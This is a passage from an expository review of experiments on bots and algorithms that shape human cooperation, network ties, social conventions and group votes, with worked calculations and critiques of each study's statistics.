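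The bot punished defectors by withdrawing its own contribution, helped others to leave them and strengthened cooperative clusters. No condition tested these separately, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the result. The researchers also designed the rule after seeing the results of Experiment 1, then compared the new groups with the bot-free groups from that experiment. Groups were therefore not randomly assigned to have the single bot, and differences between the two batches of participants could have contributed to the result.

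### Eight groups per condition

Groups with cutting bots happened to start with less cooperation than the others, at 60.4%. Across the six conditions of Experiment 1 in which people didn't know about the bots, the average starting rate was 68.2%, with a standard deviation between groups of 12.8 points. An average of eight groups will often miss the true value by 4 or 5 points, so a start this low is only somewhat unlikely. Some of the 19-point rise may be a return to the average. Measured from the common average, the rise is 11 points. The low start is much too small to explain the 43-point gap between the final rates with cutting bots and without bots.

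The statistical model probably makes the results look more certain than they are. It allows each group its own overall level of cooperation but not its own trend, even though people who react to one another can easily move a whole group's cooperation up or down. The reported tests of change within each condition do use the group as the unit, and they allow a rough comparison between conditions. The change with cutting bots differs from the change with no bots by about four standard errors (P ≈ 0.002). It differs from the change with random offers by just over two (P ≈ 0.05), which is much weaker evidence than the model's P < 0.001. *Bot Cooperation Experiment Dataset* (Shirado, 2020) contains the raw data from every session, so anyone can do the comparison properly.

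All three types of bot that made offers also increased the rewiring rate, from 5% to 16%, so groups might have done better because they could drop defectors or because they had more chances to change ties of any kind. The random condition is needed to separate these explanations. Both seem to have contributed, since random offers slowed the decline and offers to drop defectors reversed it.

But the random condition controls only for the number of offers. Fewer than a third of pairs had a tie at the start, so most random offers must at first have been chances to add one, while the cutting bots only offered to remove ties. Since people with fewer neighbours cooperate more, some of the early benefit may have come from smaller neighbourhoods, regardless of who was dropped. Bots that offered to break ties at random would have separated this effect from the effect of choosing whom to drop. Smaller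 neighbourhoods can't explain why cooperation was still high in the final rounds, though, because density had recovered by then.

The steady rate with random offers may also have been due to luck. Cooperation fell in the 2013 experiment at a rewiring rate of 30%, nearly twice as high.

### The people who lose their ties

Shirado and Christakis call the effect of the cutting bots "decentralized ostracism". Many people separately decide to leave the same person, without any authority expelling that person. A defector with four cooperating neighbours and a bot earns 50 cents per round. If the four people leave, the defector earns only 10 cents per round, from the bot. Over twenty rounds, that is a loss of $8, in a game where the average bonus was $9.50.

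The cutting bots looked only at the last round, so they treated all defectors alike, but people defect for different reasons. In the 2013 experiment, Shirado and colleagues found that some players kept defecting whatever their neighbours did. Others were conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others contribute more, and they defected because they couldn't get away from defectors. Someone who meant to exploit others all along may deserve to be cut off. Zhu describes the result as a "problem of segregation" because people who would have returned a favour also end up outside the cooperative community.

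Exclusion can also inflate the measured cooperation rate. A player with no neighbours had no choice to make that round and so wasn't counted. If ten people in a group of sixteen cooperate, the rate is 62.5%. If three of the six defectors then lose all their ties, the rate rises to ten out of thirteen, or 77%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. This effect can't explain the success of the cutting bots, because everyone in those groups kept a tie to a bot for the whole game. It could have inflated the result for the single bot, which had ties to only some of the people.

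### A planner that sees the whole network

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained software to look for a better strategy. They used the same payoffs and groups of 16, but only 15 rounds. The software acted as a "social planner" outside the game, rather than as bots among the players. It had access to every tie and everybody's latest choice, and recommended ties to make or break, which people could accept or refuse.

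The planner was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. Its reward combined the players' earnings with a measure of how good its recommendations were. Training took up to 50 million rounds, too many to play with people, so the researchers simulated players whose choices depended on how many neighbours they had and how cooperative those neighbours were. They fitted the simulated players to the behaviour of real groups in the comparison conditions, then tested the trained planner on new people.

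The experiment had three comparison conditions. One kept the network fixed. In another, the planner recommended changing 30% of all pairs at random. The third used a clustering rule, based on work by Shirado and Christakis, that separated defectors from cooperators and linked cooperators to each other. Across the four conditions, an average of 69.5% of people cooperated in the first round.

| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
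|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Clustering rule | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Cooperation rose slightly but significantly under the learned planner (P = 0.007) and declined in the other three conditions. The reported frequencies work out at about 35 recommendations per round for the learned planner and 36 for the random one, so the learned planner did not do better than the random one by making more recommendations.

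The result for the clustering rule weakens the case for exclusion. The rule did better than a fixed network, but it didn't reproduce the increase in cooperation that Shirado and Christakis found with bots that cut ties. The experiment wasn't an exact replication, because the games were shorter and no bots among the players gave money away. Still, the claim that separating people from defectors can raise cooperation, rather than only slow its decline, rests mainly on Shirado and Christakis's 2020 experiment.

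### Keeping defectors at the edge

The learned planner treated defectors differently from cooperators but did not isolate them. It nearly always recommended a tie between two cooperators, and always recommended breaking one between two defectors. Early in the game, it suggested many ties between cooperators and defectors, but later it increasingly suggested breaking them.

This produced a dense core that was 96.7% cooperators, with most defectors around the edge. A typical defector had few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators. McKee and colleagues call this approach conciliatory, and it is closer to reintegration than to ostracism. On average, defectors never earned less than cooperators, so the planner's success did not depend on making defection unprofitable. The researchers suggest that people may have cooperated anyway because they preferred fairness or wanted to conform.

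To check that they understood the neural network's strategy, the researchers wrote a simple rule that used only the two players' latest choices and the round number. For a tie between a cooperator and a defector, the rule recommended breaking the tie 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. It worked about as well as the neural network in 14 new groups. The researchers also used two other planners to test whether players had cooperated just because they had so many ties. One made networks as dense as the neural network's but ignored players' choices, and the other made the networks as dense as possible. Cooperation fell with both, steeply with the second.

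Both the learned planner and the linking bots of 2020 gave defectors ties to cooperators, yet they had opposite results. One likely reason is that the planner also surrounded cooperators with other cooperators. If Ben has eight cooperating neighbours and gains one who defects, the share of his neighbours who cooperate falls from 100% to 89%. If he has only two, it falls to 67%. The planner also kept defectors' neighbourhoods small. A defector with two cooperating neighbours sees both contribute, and would give up only 10 cents per round to do the same. The linking bots, by contrast, kept adding ties for defectors and never removed any.

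A planner can arrange all this because it can observe every pair and act on any of them. It can identify which cooperators can tolerate a defecting neighbour, and offset a risky tie in one place with safer ones elsewhere. Each of the 16 bots could make offers only to its one human neighbour, and did so regardless of what the other 15 were doing. Unlike ordinary players, the bots could find cooperators and defectors beyond their own neighbours. Even so, someone joining a group could plausibly act like the single bot, while acting like the planner would require running the network.

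*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that experiments with people and bots on changing networks have mainly used simple fixed rules rather than language models. A more flexible bot might be able to judge which defectors are worth a second chance. Zhu proposes judging them by how long they take to decide. When a defector took about 2.7 times as long over a choice, the odds that they would cooperate in the next round were 44% higher, perhaps because they were less sure about defecting. Quick defectors were less likely to change but more eager to accept new ties, so a bot that offers ties to every defector would tend to help those who are less likely to change. Zhu found these patterns in old data, and no one has yet tested a bot that uses them on a group.

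## Bots that lead by example in public-goods games

Bots that change ties give people a new way to deal with free riders. Simpler bots only play the game, contributing everything, nothing or whatever others contributed. Shirado and Christakis's always-cooperating and tit-for-tat bots failed to stop cooperation from declining. There are still good reasons to expect a bot's example to sustain cooperation, and other researchers have tested this in groups whose ties stay fixed.

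### Why one generous player might be enough

Suppose each person in a network gives the average of what their neighbours gave in the last round. A single bot that always gives 10 points out of 10 would slowly pull the whole network up to 10, because its neighbours would give a little more, then their neighbours would too, and the bot would never adjust. A bot that always gave nothing would pull everyone down to zero in the same way.

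Conditional cooperation is compatible with the usual decline in giving because people don't match each other exactly. If everybody gives 80% of the previous round's average, for example, contributions that start at 5 points fall to 0.7 by the tenth round. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), simulated conditional cooperators began by giving 48% of what they had and ended at 7%, much as people do. Giving did not decline in most groups of language-model agents playing the same game, so such an agent might give steadily in a human group even without being programmed to.

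A generous bot should raise giving even if people give only 80% of their neighbours' average. If each person has five neighbours, one of them a bot that always gives 10 points, giving settles at about 4.4 points instead of falling to zero. This assumes that people can see what the bot gives and respond by giving more rather than by taking advantage. For the effect to spread, the increase must also be large enough to influence their other neighbours.

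### One generous neighbour out of five

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) tested the argument on networks of 24 players, each with five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. Each contributed point returned 0.4 points to the contributor and 0.4 to each neighbour, so the contributor lost 0.6 points but the six players together received 2.4. After each round, players saw what each neighbour had contributed.

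The five network layouts ranged from four separate groups of six, with everyone linked to everyone else in their group, to a random network. In 23 games without bots, the layout made no significant difference to cooperation. Many theorists had expected tightly knit groups to sustain more cooperation because generous neighbours could reinforce one another.

In another 30 games, bots took over four of the positions, giving 10 points every round in 13 games and nothing in the other 17. The researchers chose the positions so that almost every person had exactly one bot among their five neighbours. People gave more when the bots were generous and less when they were selfish, so they did behave as conditional cooperators. This behaviour also helps explain why the layout didn't matter. People who shared a bot as a neighbour gave more similar amounts if they were also linked to each other, but that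 made them more alike in selfishness as well as in generosity.

Suri and Watts also calculated that for each point the generous bots gave above the average contribution in games without bots, the twenty people together gave 0.80 to 1.38 extra points, depending on the layout. Each bot had five neighbours, so this is 0.16 to 0.28 points per neighbour. At that rate, if a bot gives 5 points more than the person it replaces, each neighbour gives about one point more. People who matched 80% of their neighbours' average would eventually have given 2.2 points more.

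Each point a bot contributed brought roughly one more from the people around it, a modest but useful effect. The estimate is imprecise because each layout had only two to four games with generous bots. The games also drew on a panel of just 152 people, some of whom played as many as 40 times. Games that share players aren't fully independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent games would. Suri and Watts found no difference between the average contributions of experienced players and newcomers.

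### Does generosity travel?

Nearly everyone in these games had a bot as a neighbour, so the results couldn't show whether the effect reached people who didn't. To test this, Suri and Watts ran 20 more games with the four generous bots placed in two adjacent pairs. Some people had two bots as neighbours, while others were connected to a bot only through a neighbour.

People two steps from a bot gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in games without bots. Suri and Watts conclude that generosity influenced only direct neighbours, but the effect on people two steps away may have been too small to detect. If a person gives 0.2 points more for each extra point from a neighbour, someone two steps from the bot should give about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 points more for each extra point the bot gives. If the bot gives 5 extra points, that person should give about 0.2 points more.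 The effect could be somewhat larger if several routes through the network connect them, but average giving varied considerably between games, so a difference this small could easily go undetected in 20 games.

People with two bot neighbours gave more than people with none, but less than people with one had given in the earlier games. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity tempts people to free-ride. Another possibility is that the human neighbours of people with two bot neighbours were less generous. In the earlier games, nearly all of a person's human neighbours also had a bot neighbour, whereas in the later games some had none. This could matter if a bot's influence does reach slightly beyond its immediate neighbours.

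Liu, Safin and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, used a simpler design in which influence could follow only one path. They had 125 students play two-person public-goods games in a chain. A computer-controlled player gave either 9 or 1 of its 10 tokens to a joint project with the first student. That student then played with a second student, who had not played with the computer player, and the second student then played with a new partner.

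First students gave 4.84 tokens in their next game after a generous computer partner and 2.90 after a selfish one, or about 0.24 tokens more for each extra token the computer had given. Second students gave 3.81 tokens in the generous chains and 3.52 in the selfish ones, or 0.04 tokens more for each extra token from the computer, which was not a significant difference. If the second response had been as strong as the first, the effect on second students would have been 0.24 × 0.24, or about 0.06, so the effect faded about as fast as expected.

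Liu and colleagues offer another reason why the effect of a bot's example fades. The example makes people more generous than they usually are, but not necessarily generous by the next person's standards. Suppose Ana normally gives 1 token and a generous bot brings her up to 3. Ben, who normally gives 6 and knows nothing about Ana's past, sees only that she gives 3 and may well cut his own contribution.

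Fowler and Christakis, by contrast, reported in 2010 that cooperation spread three steps, based on a reanalysis of games in which people joined a new group of strangers every round. Liu and colleagues point out that Fowler and Christakis's estimate at two steps was only 0.07 units per unit given. That is close to the 0.04 in the chains, even though the two studies draw opposite conclusions. Suri and Watts add that "distance" meant something different in the reshuffled games, because each step also took a round, and some of the influence could reflect people sticking to their own earlier behaviour.

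Selfishness may spread more readily than generosity. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, students gave about 1.6 tokens less after a selfish partner but only 0.6 more after a generous one, and the increase could be due to chance. Giving also tends to fall when people repeat these games, and a general fall of half a token would produce this asymmetry. However, giving did not fall significantly among the second group of students, whose partners gave more ordinary amounts.

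*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* found a similar asymmetry in games without bots. On fixed networks, a cooperator's odds of switching to defection were about ten times higher when all their neighbours had defected than when all had cooperated. A defector's odds of switching to cooperation were only about twice as high when all their neighbours had cooperated as when none had. Only defection spread in three earlier experiments on fixed networks, where players could see their neighbours' earnings. Seeing them may have reminded defectors that cooperating would cost them money.

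Suri and Watts, however, found that selfish bots lowered giving about as much as generous bots raised it. They did not test whether the influence of selfish bots spreads further, because all the bots in their 20 additional games were generous.

### A bot hidden in the group total

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), players could not see how much each of the others gave. Groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds of a public-goods game, and the final sample had 236 people. Every player received 100 tokens per round. The software multiplied the total contribution by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. The bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average from the previous round.

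A bot that gives everything puts in 100 tokens, which become 150, so each of the four players receives 37.5 from its contribution. The table shows what Ana would see and earn if she and the other two people each gave 40.

| Bot's contribution | Group total | Ana's share | Ana's earnings, including the 60 tokens she kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 220 | 82.5 | 142.5 |
| 40 (matches the average) | 160 | 60 | 120 |
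| 0 | 120 | 45 | 105 |

Ana earns 37.5 more tokens per round with the generous bot than with the selfish one, whether or not she follows its example. Over ten rounds that is 375 tokens, worth 25 pence in this experiment.

Ana, who gave 40, learns only the total and her own earnings. If the total is 220, she knows the other three players gave 180 between them. They may have given 60 each, which would make her the least generous member of the group, or one may have given 100 and the other two 40, which would make her typical and that one player unusually generous. She can tell from the total roughly how cooperative the group is, but not whether anybody is setting an example.

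Mutzner and colleagues found that contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40 with every kind of bot, although they had predicted that generous bots would raise contributions and free-riding bots would lower them. Groups with a generous bot tended to give the most and those with a matching bot the least, but the averages largely overlapped.

In the statistical model, people with a free-riding bot gave 1.1 tokens more than those with a generous one (95% confidence interval from 4.5 fewer to 6.7 more). People with a matching bot gave 2.8 fewer tokens than those with a generous one (95% confidence interval from 8.2 fewer to 2.6 more).

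These intervals are probably too narrow, because the model doesn't account for the similarity of people in the same group. There were about 80 groups, roughly 26 for each kind of bot. With an intracluster correlation of 0.3, the design effect for three people per group is 1.6, and the first interval would widen to roughly 6 fewer to 8 more tokens. A difference of 10 tokens would still be unlikely, but one of 5 would be plausible. The researchers formally ruled out an effect larger than 5 tokens for the bot's label as human or AI, but not for its strategy.

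The model also removes part of the effect of a good example, because it compares the bots after adjusting for what the others gave in the previous round. A generous bot would influence Ana mainly by raising that amount. People in the experiment gave 0.14 tokens more for each additional token that others had given. If "others" means the average of the other three players, including the bot, a bot that gives 100 tokens instead of nothing raises that average by 33. Ana would then give almost 5 tokens more in the next round, but the comparison of strategies would not include this increase.

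The unadjusted averages don't have this problem, and they also differed by only a few tokens. The results are compatible with a small influence of about 0.05 tokens for each token the bot gives, roughly a quarter of the response per neighbour in Suri and Watts's experiment, so they don't show that the bots had no influence.

The matching bot also barely rewarded anyone for cooperating. Each token Ana gives costs her 0.625 tokens after she gets her share back. Her token raises the bot's later contributions by a total of about a third of a token, of which she gets only an eighth of a token. Tit-for-tat works much better between two players, because the whole response goes to the person who caused it.

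### A crowd of cooperating bots

A large majority might be more persuasive than a single example. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025), 1,997 people each played 11 rounds with 20 bots. Over the game, the share of bots that cooperated rose from 10% to 90%, whatever the person did. Each person played separately, so the observations are independent, but the design can't show whether one person's behaviour would influence another's.

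The game was a "minority game", in which players who make the less popular choice earn more. A cooperator earned 6 points for each bot that cooperated and 4 for each that defected. A defector earned 10 points for each bot that cooperated and nothing for each that defected. The table gives the average points per bot.

| Bots that cooperate | Earnings from cooperating | Earnings from defecting |
|---|---|---|
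| 10% | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 5.8 | 9.0 |

On average, people cooperated less when more of the bots cooperated. The share of people who cooperated was 63.9% when half the bots did and 51.7% when 90% did. Still, about half the people were willing to give up more than a third of what they could have earned.

Verginer and colleagues classified 30% of participants as "herding" because they cooperated more often after most bots had begun to cooperate. By the same measure, 50% moved against the majority and 20% didn't change. They tested the 30% against a prediction of zero, but with five choices in each half of the game, someone who tossed a coin every time would count as herding about 38% of the time.

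The middle round, which did not affect the classification, provides better evidence. In that round, 82.8% of the "herding" participants cooperated, compared with 47.5% of those who moved against the majority, so the two types behaved differently. But the bots' cooperation only ever increased, and some people may have become more cooperative over time for other reasons. Confusion could also have contributed, because the researchers presented the payoffs as an ordinary dilemma with an added bonus to make people look to others for cues.

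This was a hard test of leading by example, because the reward for defecting grew as more bots cooperated. In an ordinary public-goods game, the gain from keeping a point is the same whatever others do. The experiment shows that a crowd of cooperators can lead some people to cooperate more and others less, so the average response may hide much of the influence on individuals.

### What would make an example stronger

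Simple contagion works better in coordination games, where one player's move can give a neighbour a reason to move too. In a public-goods game, following a generous neighbour still costs money. A player may do so out of fairness or because they expect others to reciprocate, but they can also just take the extra income from the neighbour's contributions. Tsvetkova and colleagues note in their review that some simulations predict a few persistently generous bots can spread cooperation, especially when people tend to imitate others. The experiments, however, suggest that people only partly imitate generosity.

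Making individual contributions visible would probably help. Suri and Watts found a clear response to bots whose contributions neighbours could see, whereas Mutzner and colleagues found no clear response to bots whose contributions were hidden. The two experiments also differed in group size, payoffs and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. However, *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* cites an earlier public-goods experiment in which less accurate information about individual choices had no significant effect on cooperation, as long as the group average was accurate. Mutzner and colleagues recommend running the same game with and without individual feedback.

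Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Tsvetkova and Macy in which people who had received a stranger's generosity became more likely to help someone else, while those who only observed how often others were generous became less likely to do so. Showing people how much everyone is giving could therefore discourage those who conclude that their own help isn't needed.

Repeated contact gives people time to learn that a generous player will remain generous, and a relationship worth maintaining. Direct influence doesn't require it, since the students in the chains responded after one game, and with a new partner. Its main advantage should be that a player can reward those who respond, but a bot that always gives doesn't use this. Ana loses nothing by free-riding on such a bot, and she can be more certain of that the longer they play.

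Reciprocating bots give a person a better reason to cooperate if they make up a large share of her neighbours. Suppose Ana has four human neighbours and one tit-for-tat bot in the game used by Shirado and Christakis. Cooperating costs her 25 cents per round, and the bot's cooperation in return is worth only 10. With three such bots and two human neighbours, she would still pay 25 cents but get 30 back from the bots. These experiments didn't test that arrangement. Adding bots that cooperate unconditionally may not have the same effect, as the behaviour of people next to two generous bots showed.

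Punishing free riders could also help an example spread. Bond (2019), in *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, analysed laboratory games with different rules for punishing other players. Cooperation spread from person to person under all the rules, but it lasted more rounds and reached further when punishers gave up little and their targets lost a lot. A generous bot might therefore have more influence in a group that already has a way to discourage free riding.

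## Committed minorities that overturn a convention

A convention is a choice people make mainly because others make it, such as shaking hands rather than bowing, or writing "centre" rather than "center". A few bots might change a convention more easily than they could make people more generous. People who follow a generous bot's example give something up, but they lose nothing by adopting a bot's new name for something once enough other people use it too.

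A committed minority is a set of players who always make the same choice, whatever others do, in order to change the group's convention. Researchers call the smallest minority that succeeds the critical mass. Published estimates range from 3.5% to 40% of the population, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a review of mathematical models.

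### How often a person must hear the new name

Many of these models use the naming game, in which players try to agree on a name for an object. Two players meet at random, and one says a name they know. If the listener doesn't know it, they add it to their list. If the listener does know it, both players forget every other name.

Suppose everyone calls the woman in a picture Lucy, except for a few committed players who always say Mary. Ben knows only "Lucy". The first time he hears "Mary", he adds it to his list, and if he hears it again at his next meeting, he forgets "Lucy". If 10% of the players are committed, he has a 1% chance of meeting two of them in a row. Xie and colleagues calculated in 2011 that about 10% is enough to overturn a convention in this game.

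In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) assumed that people are harder to convert. In their model, a player remembers the names heard in the last M meetings and uses the most common one, because it is the most likely to match. If M is 12, Ben is sure to switch only if he heard "Mary" in at least seven of those meetings. With 10% committed players, the chance of that is about 1 in 20,000.

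A critical mass exists only under a rule of this kind. In a model where people simply copy one another, a single committed player can eventually lead the whole population, according to *The emergence of consensus*, a review of such models.

### Why a few percentage points matter

If 20% of the players are committed, Ben has a 0.4% chance of hearing "Mary" in at least seven of 12 meetings. At 25%, the chance is 1.4%. Both chances are small, but each person who switches makes others more likely to hear "Mary".

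The table shows this process in a very large group. At each step, everybody has 12 new meetings and then chooses a name, tossing a coin if they have heard both names equally often. Each figure is the share of uncommitted players who say "Mary".

| Step | 20% committed | 25% committed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 9% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 13 | 1.6% | 24% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 46% |
| 17 | 1.6% | 99% |

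When 20% of players are committed, the few people who switch raise the share saying "Mary" only from 20% to 21%, and then it stops rising. At 25%, each small increase leads to another, so the share grows slowly at first and then very quickly. The threshold in this calculation is 24.2%, the same value that Centola and colleagues found by simulating 1,000 players. The steps in the calculation don't correspond to rounds of an experiment, because real memories change one meeting at a time.

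### Ten groups and a new name

To test the prediction, Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed them a face, which stayed the same throughout the game. Both players typed a name for the face. They gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, then saw what their partner had typed. Players didn't know who their partner was or how large the group was.

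Every group soon settled on a name. The confederates, who had usually entered nothing until then, all began to enter the same new name. The researchers chose new names that had often become conventions in earlier experiments, so they weren't odd.

The experiment used five pairs of groups. In each pair, the committed minority made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other. In the five groups with the smaller minorities, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name in the final round. Centola reports in *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, published in Atlas of Science, that minorities of 17%, 19% and 21% failed. Minorities of 25 to 27% won over 72 to 100% of the other players, and a minority of 31% won over all of them.

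Ten groups are enough to show that larger minorities achieved higher adoption rates. If size made no difference, there would be a 0.8% chance (2 of 252 possible arrangements) that the five groups with the larger minorities would have either the five highest or the five lowest rates.

Centola told Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that four confederates in a group of 20 had no effect, while five converted the whole group. Each person had 19 possible partners, so the fifth confederate raised the share of meetings with a confederate from 21% to 26%, past the predicted threshold. But this compares only two groups, and in the researchers' simulations of groups this small, luck strongly influenced the outcome at shares between about 20% and 30%.

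The unsuccessful minorities still did harm. In groups where a fifth of the players refused to use the established name, people lost money in about a fifth of their meetings. A successful minority eventually restored agreement, but the new name earned players no more than the old one.

### Were the confederates bots?

Researchers often cite this experiment as evidence about bots. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, for example, describes the confederates as "computer bots". Centola and colleagues do not specify in the article or its supplement whether the confederates were people or software. They call the confederates "confederate participants", and Centola calls them an "activist group" in *Atlas of Science*.

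Whether the confederates were people or bots may not matter much for the result. They only entered a fixed name, which a program could do equally well, and their partners saw nothing else of them. Centola told *Scientific American* that bots could replace a committed minority in places where people can't tell them from humans. The experiment therefore shows that a minority following a very simple rule can overturn a convention when people have no reason to suspect a machine.

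The same review wrongly reports that the experiment confirmed the original naming game. Centola and colleagues found that their results did not match models that put the critical mass at 10%. The prediction of about 25% came from the rule based on the last 12 meetings.

### How firm is the 25% figure?

No group had a minority between 21% and 25%, so the data can't show where in that range the change occurs. *Scientific American* reported that the old name survived "all the way up to 24 percent", but that figure must come from the model.

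The critical mass that the model predicts depends heavily on M, the number of past meetings people remember. According to Centola and colleagues, it is just over 10% if players use their last four meetings and 40% if they use their last 100. The researchers estimated M by checking which value best predicted people's choices. With a memory of more than ten meetings, the model predicted about 80% of choices correctly. Most choices are easy to predict in a group where nearly everyone keeps using the same name, so this accuracy is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers also describe 12 meetings as a lower bound for M, and a longer memory would mean a higher critical mass.

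A minority's success also depends on how long the game lasts. Centola and colleagues counted a minority as successful if more than half of the others were using its name by the end of the game, and games lasted about 45 rounds on average. In their model, a committed minority of any size wins eventually, though a small one might need a very long time. A "failed" minority is therefore one that didn't succeed in the time allowed. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024), another modelling study, likewise found that a simulation can miss a change if it ends too soon.

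The players also earned the same for matching on either name, whereas people are often attached to their established habits. Centola and colleagues also modelled such attachment, and concluded that a minority would need to be only marginally larger if people favoured the old convention. That can be true only if the preference is mild. If matching on "Lucy", the old name, pays twice as much as matching on "Mary", Ben needs to hear "Mary" in more than eight of 12 meetings before he prefers to switch. The calculation behind the table then gives a critical mass of about 43%. If matching on "Mary" pays twice as much as matching on "Lucy", the critical mass is just under 10%.

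An experiment by Andreoni and colleagues shows that incentives can also prevent change entirely. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* describes how 54 groups of 20 people played a game in which their preferences gradually changed, but anyone who departed from the majority paid a penalty. When the incentives put the critical mass above 35%, the probability of change quickly dropped to zero because too few people were willing to go first. A committed minority would be most useful in such a group, but it would have to be large.

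Language-model agents favour some names over others. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested groups made up entirely of these agents in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). A committed minority could overturn a convention in these groups too, but it had to be larger when the model tended to favour the established name. Groups running on one model, Llama 3.1 70B, abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents. These results concern the biases of particular models and don't help establish the critical mass for people.

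Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be a universal value. Later authors tend to give a range, such as the 20–30% in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026). Even this range applies mainly to games like the one in the experiment, where strangers meet in pairs, remember about a dozen meetings and don't care which name the group adopts.

### Bots that never give in

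In a later experiment, the committed minority certainly consisted of bots. Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021), in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, formed 20 groups of 12 players, with two, three or four bots in each group. The players acted as members of an imaginary company board choosing between two products. After each round, everyone saw how many of the others had chosen each product. People earned a group bonus only if the vote became unanimous within 24 rounds, and the bonus shrank with every round. The researchers told participants to expect some deception but did not mention bots.

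At first, all but one of the bots supported whichever product was more popular. As soon as all the people agreed on it, every bot switched to the other product and kept supporting it. In 16 of the 20 groups, the people eventually switched too. The change was usually abrupt, even in three groups where most people had stuck with the first product for many rounds.

This success rate is weak evidence about the critical mass in the naming experiment. Because the bots never gave in, their product was the only one that could win. A person who realised this would have done best to switch immediately, even with only one bot. In the naming experiment, by contrast, a person who kept the old name still earned money whenever they met somebody else who used it.

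People also had little history with the original convention to overcome. In 18 of the 20 groups, they had agreed on the first product within one to three rounds. Before the game, 32 of the 180 recruits dropped out, and Ye and colleagues replaced them with other bots that followed the majority. Some groups therefore contained more bots than the number of committed bots suggests.

The experiment is more informative about individuals. People tended to repeat their previous choice, but also to join whichever side had just grown. Some, whom Ye and colleagues call explorers, were quick to try the minority's option, while others waited until it was clearly winning. The researchers built these differences into a model and simulated 1,000 players. Minorities above 25% always succeeded quickly, and those below 19% did not succeed within 50,000 rounds. Between 19% and 25%, success depended on the number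 of explorers. Two groups with the same number of bots could therefore respond very differently, although these estimates come from a game in which the bots held a veto.

### Two saboteurs among 22 players

A minority that only wants to prevent agreement has an easier task. Hajaj, Yu and colleagues (2018) studied human adversaries, not bots, in *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks*. Twenty ordinary players had 60 seconds to agree on red or green, and could see only their network neighbours' choices. Each earned a 20-cent bonus if all twenty agreed. In some games, two or five extra players secretly earned 40 cents if the others failed.

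Without adversaries, groups agreed in 58% of games. Two adversaries, 9% of the players, significantly reduced that rate, and five reduced it further. A few adversaries can succeed because one dissenting player out of twenty is enough to prevent agreement.

Part of the effect came from the adversaries' positions in the network. In 16% of games with two adversaries and 34% of those with five, removing them would have split the network into disconnected parts. Two separate groups that each agree 58% of the time, and pick a colour independently, would both settle on the same colour in only 17% of games. The actual rate in these networks was 14 to 15%, so the adversaries evidently didn't pass information from one side to the other, though they could have.

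Allowing neighbours to exchange messages raised the rate of agreement by 23.5% without adversaries, by 35.1% with two and by 54.5% with five. The adversaries also sent messages, which were more misleading than other players' but rarely blatant lies. They averaged 3.9 messages per game, compared with 20.6 for ordinary players. Hajaj and colleagues suggest that they held back to avoid detection. A bot that always opposed its neighbours might do less damage, because people would learn to ignore it.

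The study's 1,080 games involved only 556 people, who played 50 to 65 games in a session. That makes about 20 sessions, so the evidence is less extensive than the number of games suggests. But the researchers varied the number of adversaries from game to game, so differences between participants are unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

### A minority that can change its mind

Most real minorities consist of people who can be persuaded. In *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 456 students in 16 groups of about 28. The students rated their opinions on three political and commercial questions from 1 to 99, then revised them three times after seeing the answers of five others. In each group, the software identified seven people, about 25%, whose answers were close to one another but far from the rest,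 and who had not been told to stick to their opinions.

The two sides moved towards each other, but the minority generally moved further. Some of this movement would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for an unusual first answer tend to give a more ordinary one the next time. The students had no reward for agreeing and only three chances to revise, so the experiment did not test the critical mass needed to overturn a convention. Still, making up a quarter of the group was not enough for the minority to prevail.

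In half the groups, the software made sure that three of the five people each minority member saw in the first round also belonged to the minority. Those members stayed closer to their original views, and the majority moved further towards them. When the software instead matched everyone with people who held similar opinions, minority members held on to their views even more firmly but had less influence on the majority, who saw less of them.

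## Bots that change what people see of others' opinions

The committed minorities in the naming game won people over by meeting them repeatedly. In many other situations, people learn what others think from a summary: a poll, an average, a star rating or a feed sorted by a recommendation algorithm. A bot that changes the summary can influence people who never interact with it, and they usually can't tell how much of what they see comes from bots.

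### A vote that somebody has to concede

Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019), in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, designed a voting game for two parties, yellow and purple, with 12 players each. For 240 seconds, players could change their declared vote while watching a running poll of the players linked to them. Only the final votes counted. If a party reached 60% of the votes, its members earned $2 each and the other party's members 50 cents each. If neither party reached 60%, everyone earned only the $1 fee for taking part.

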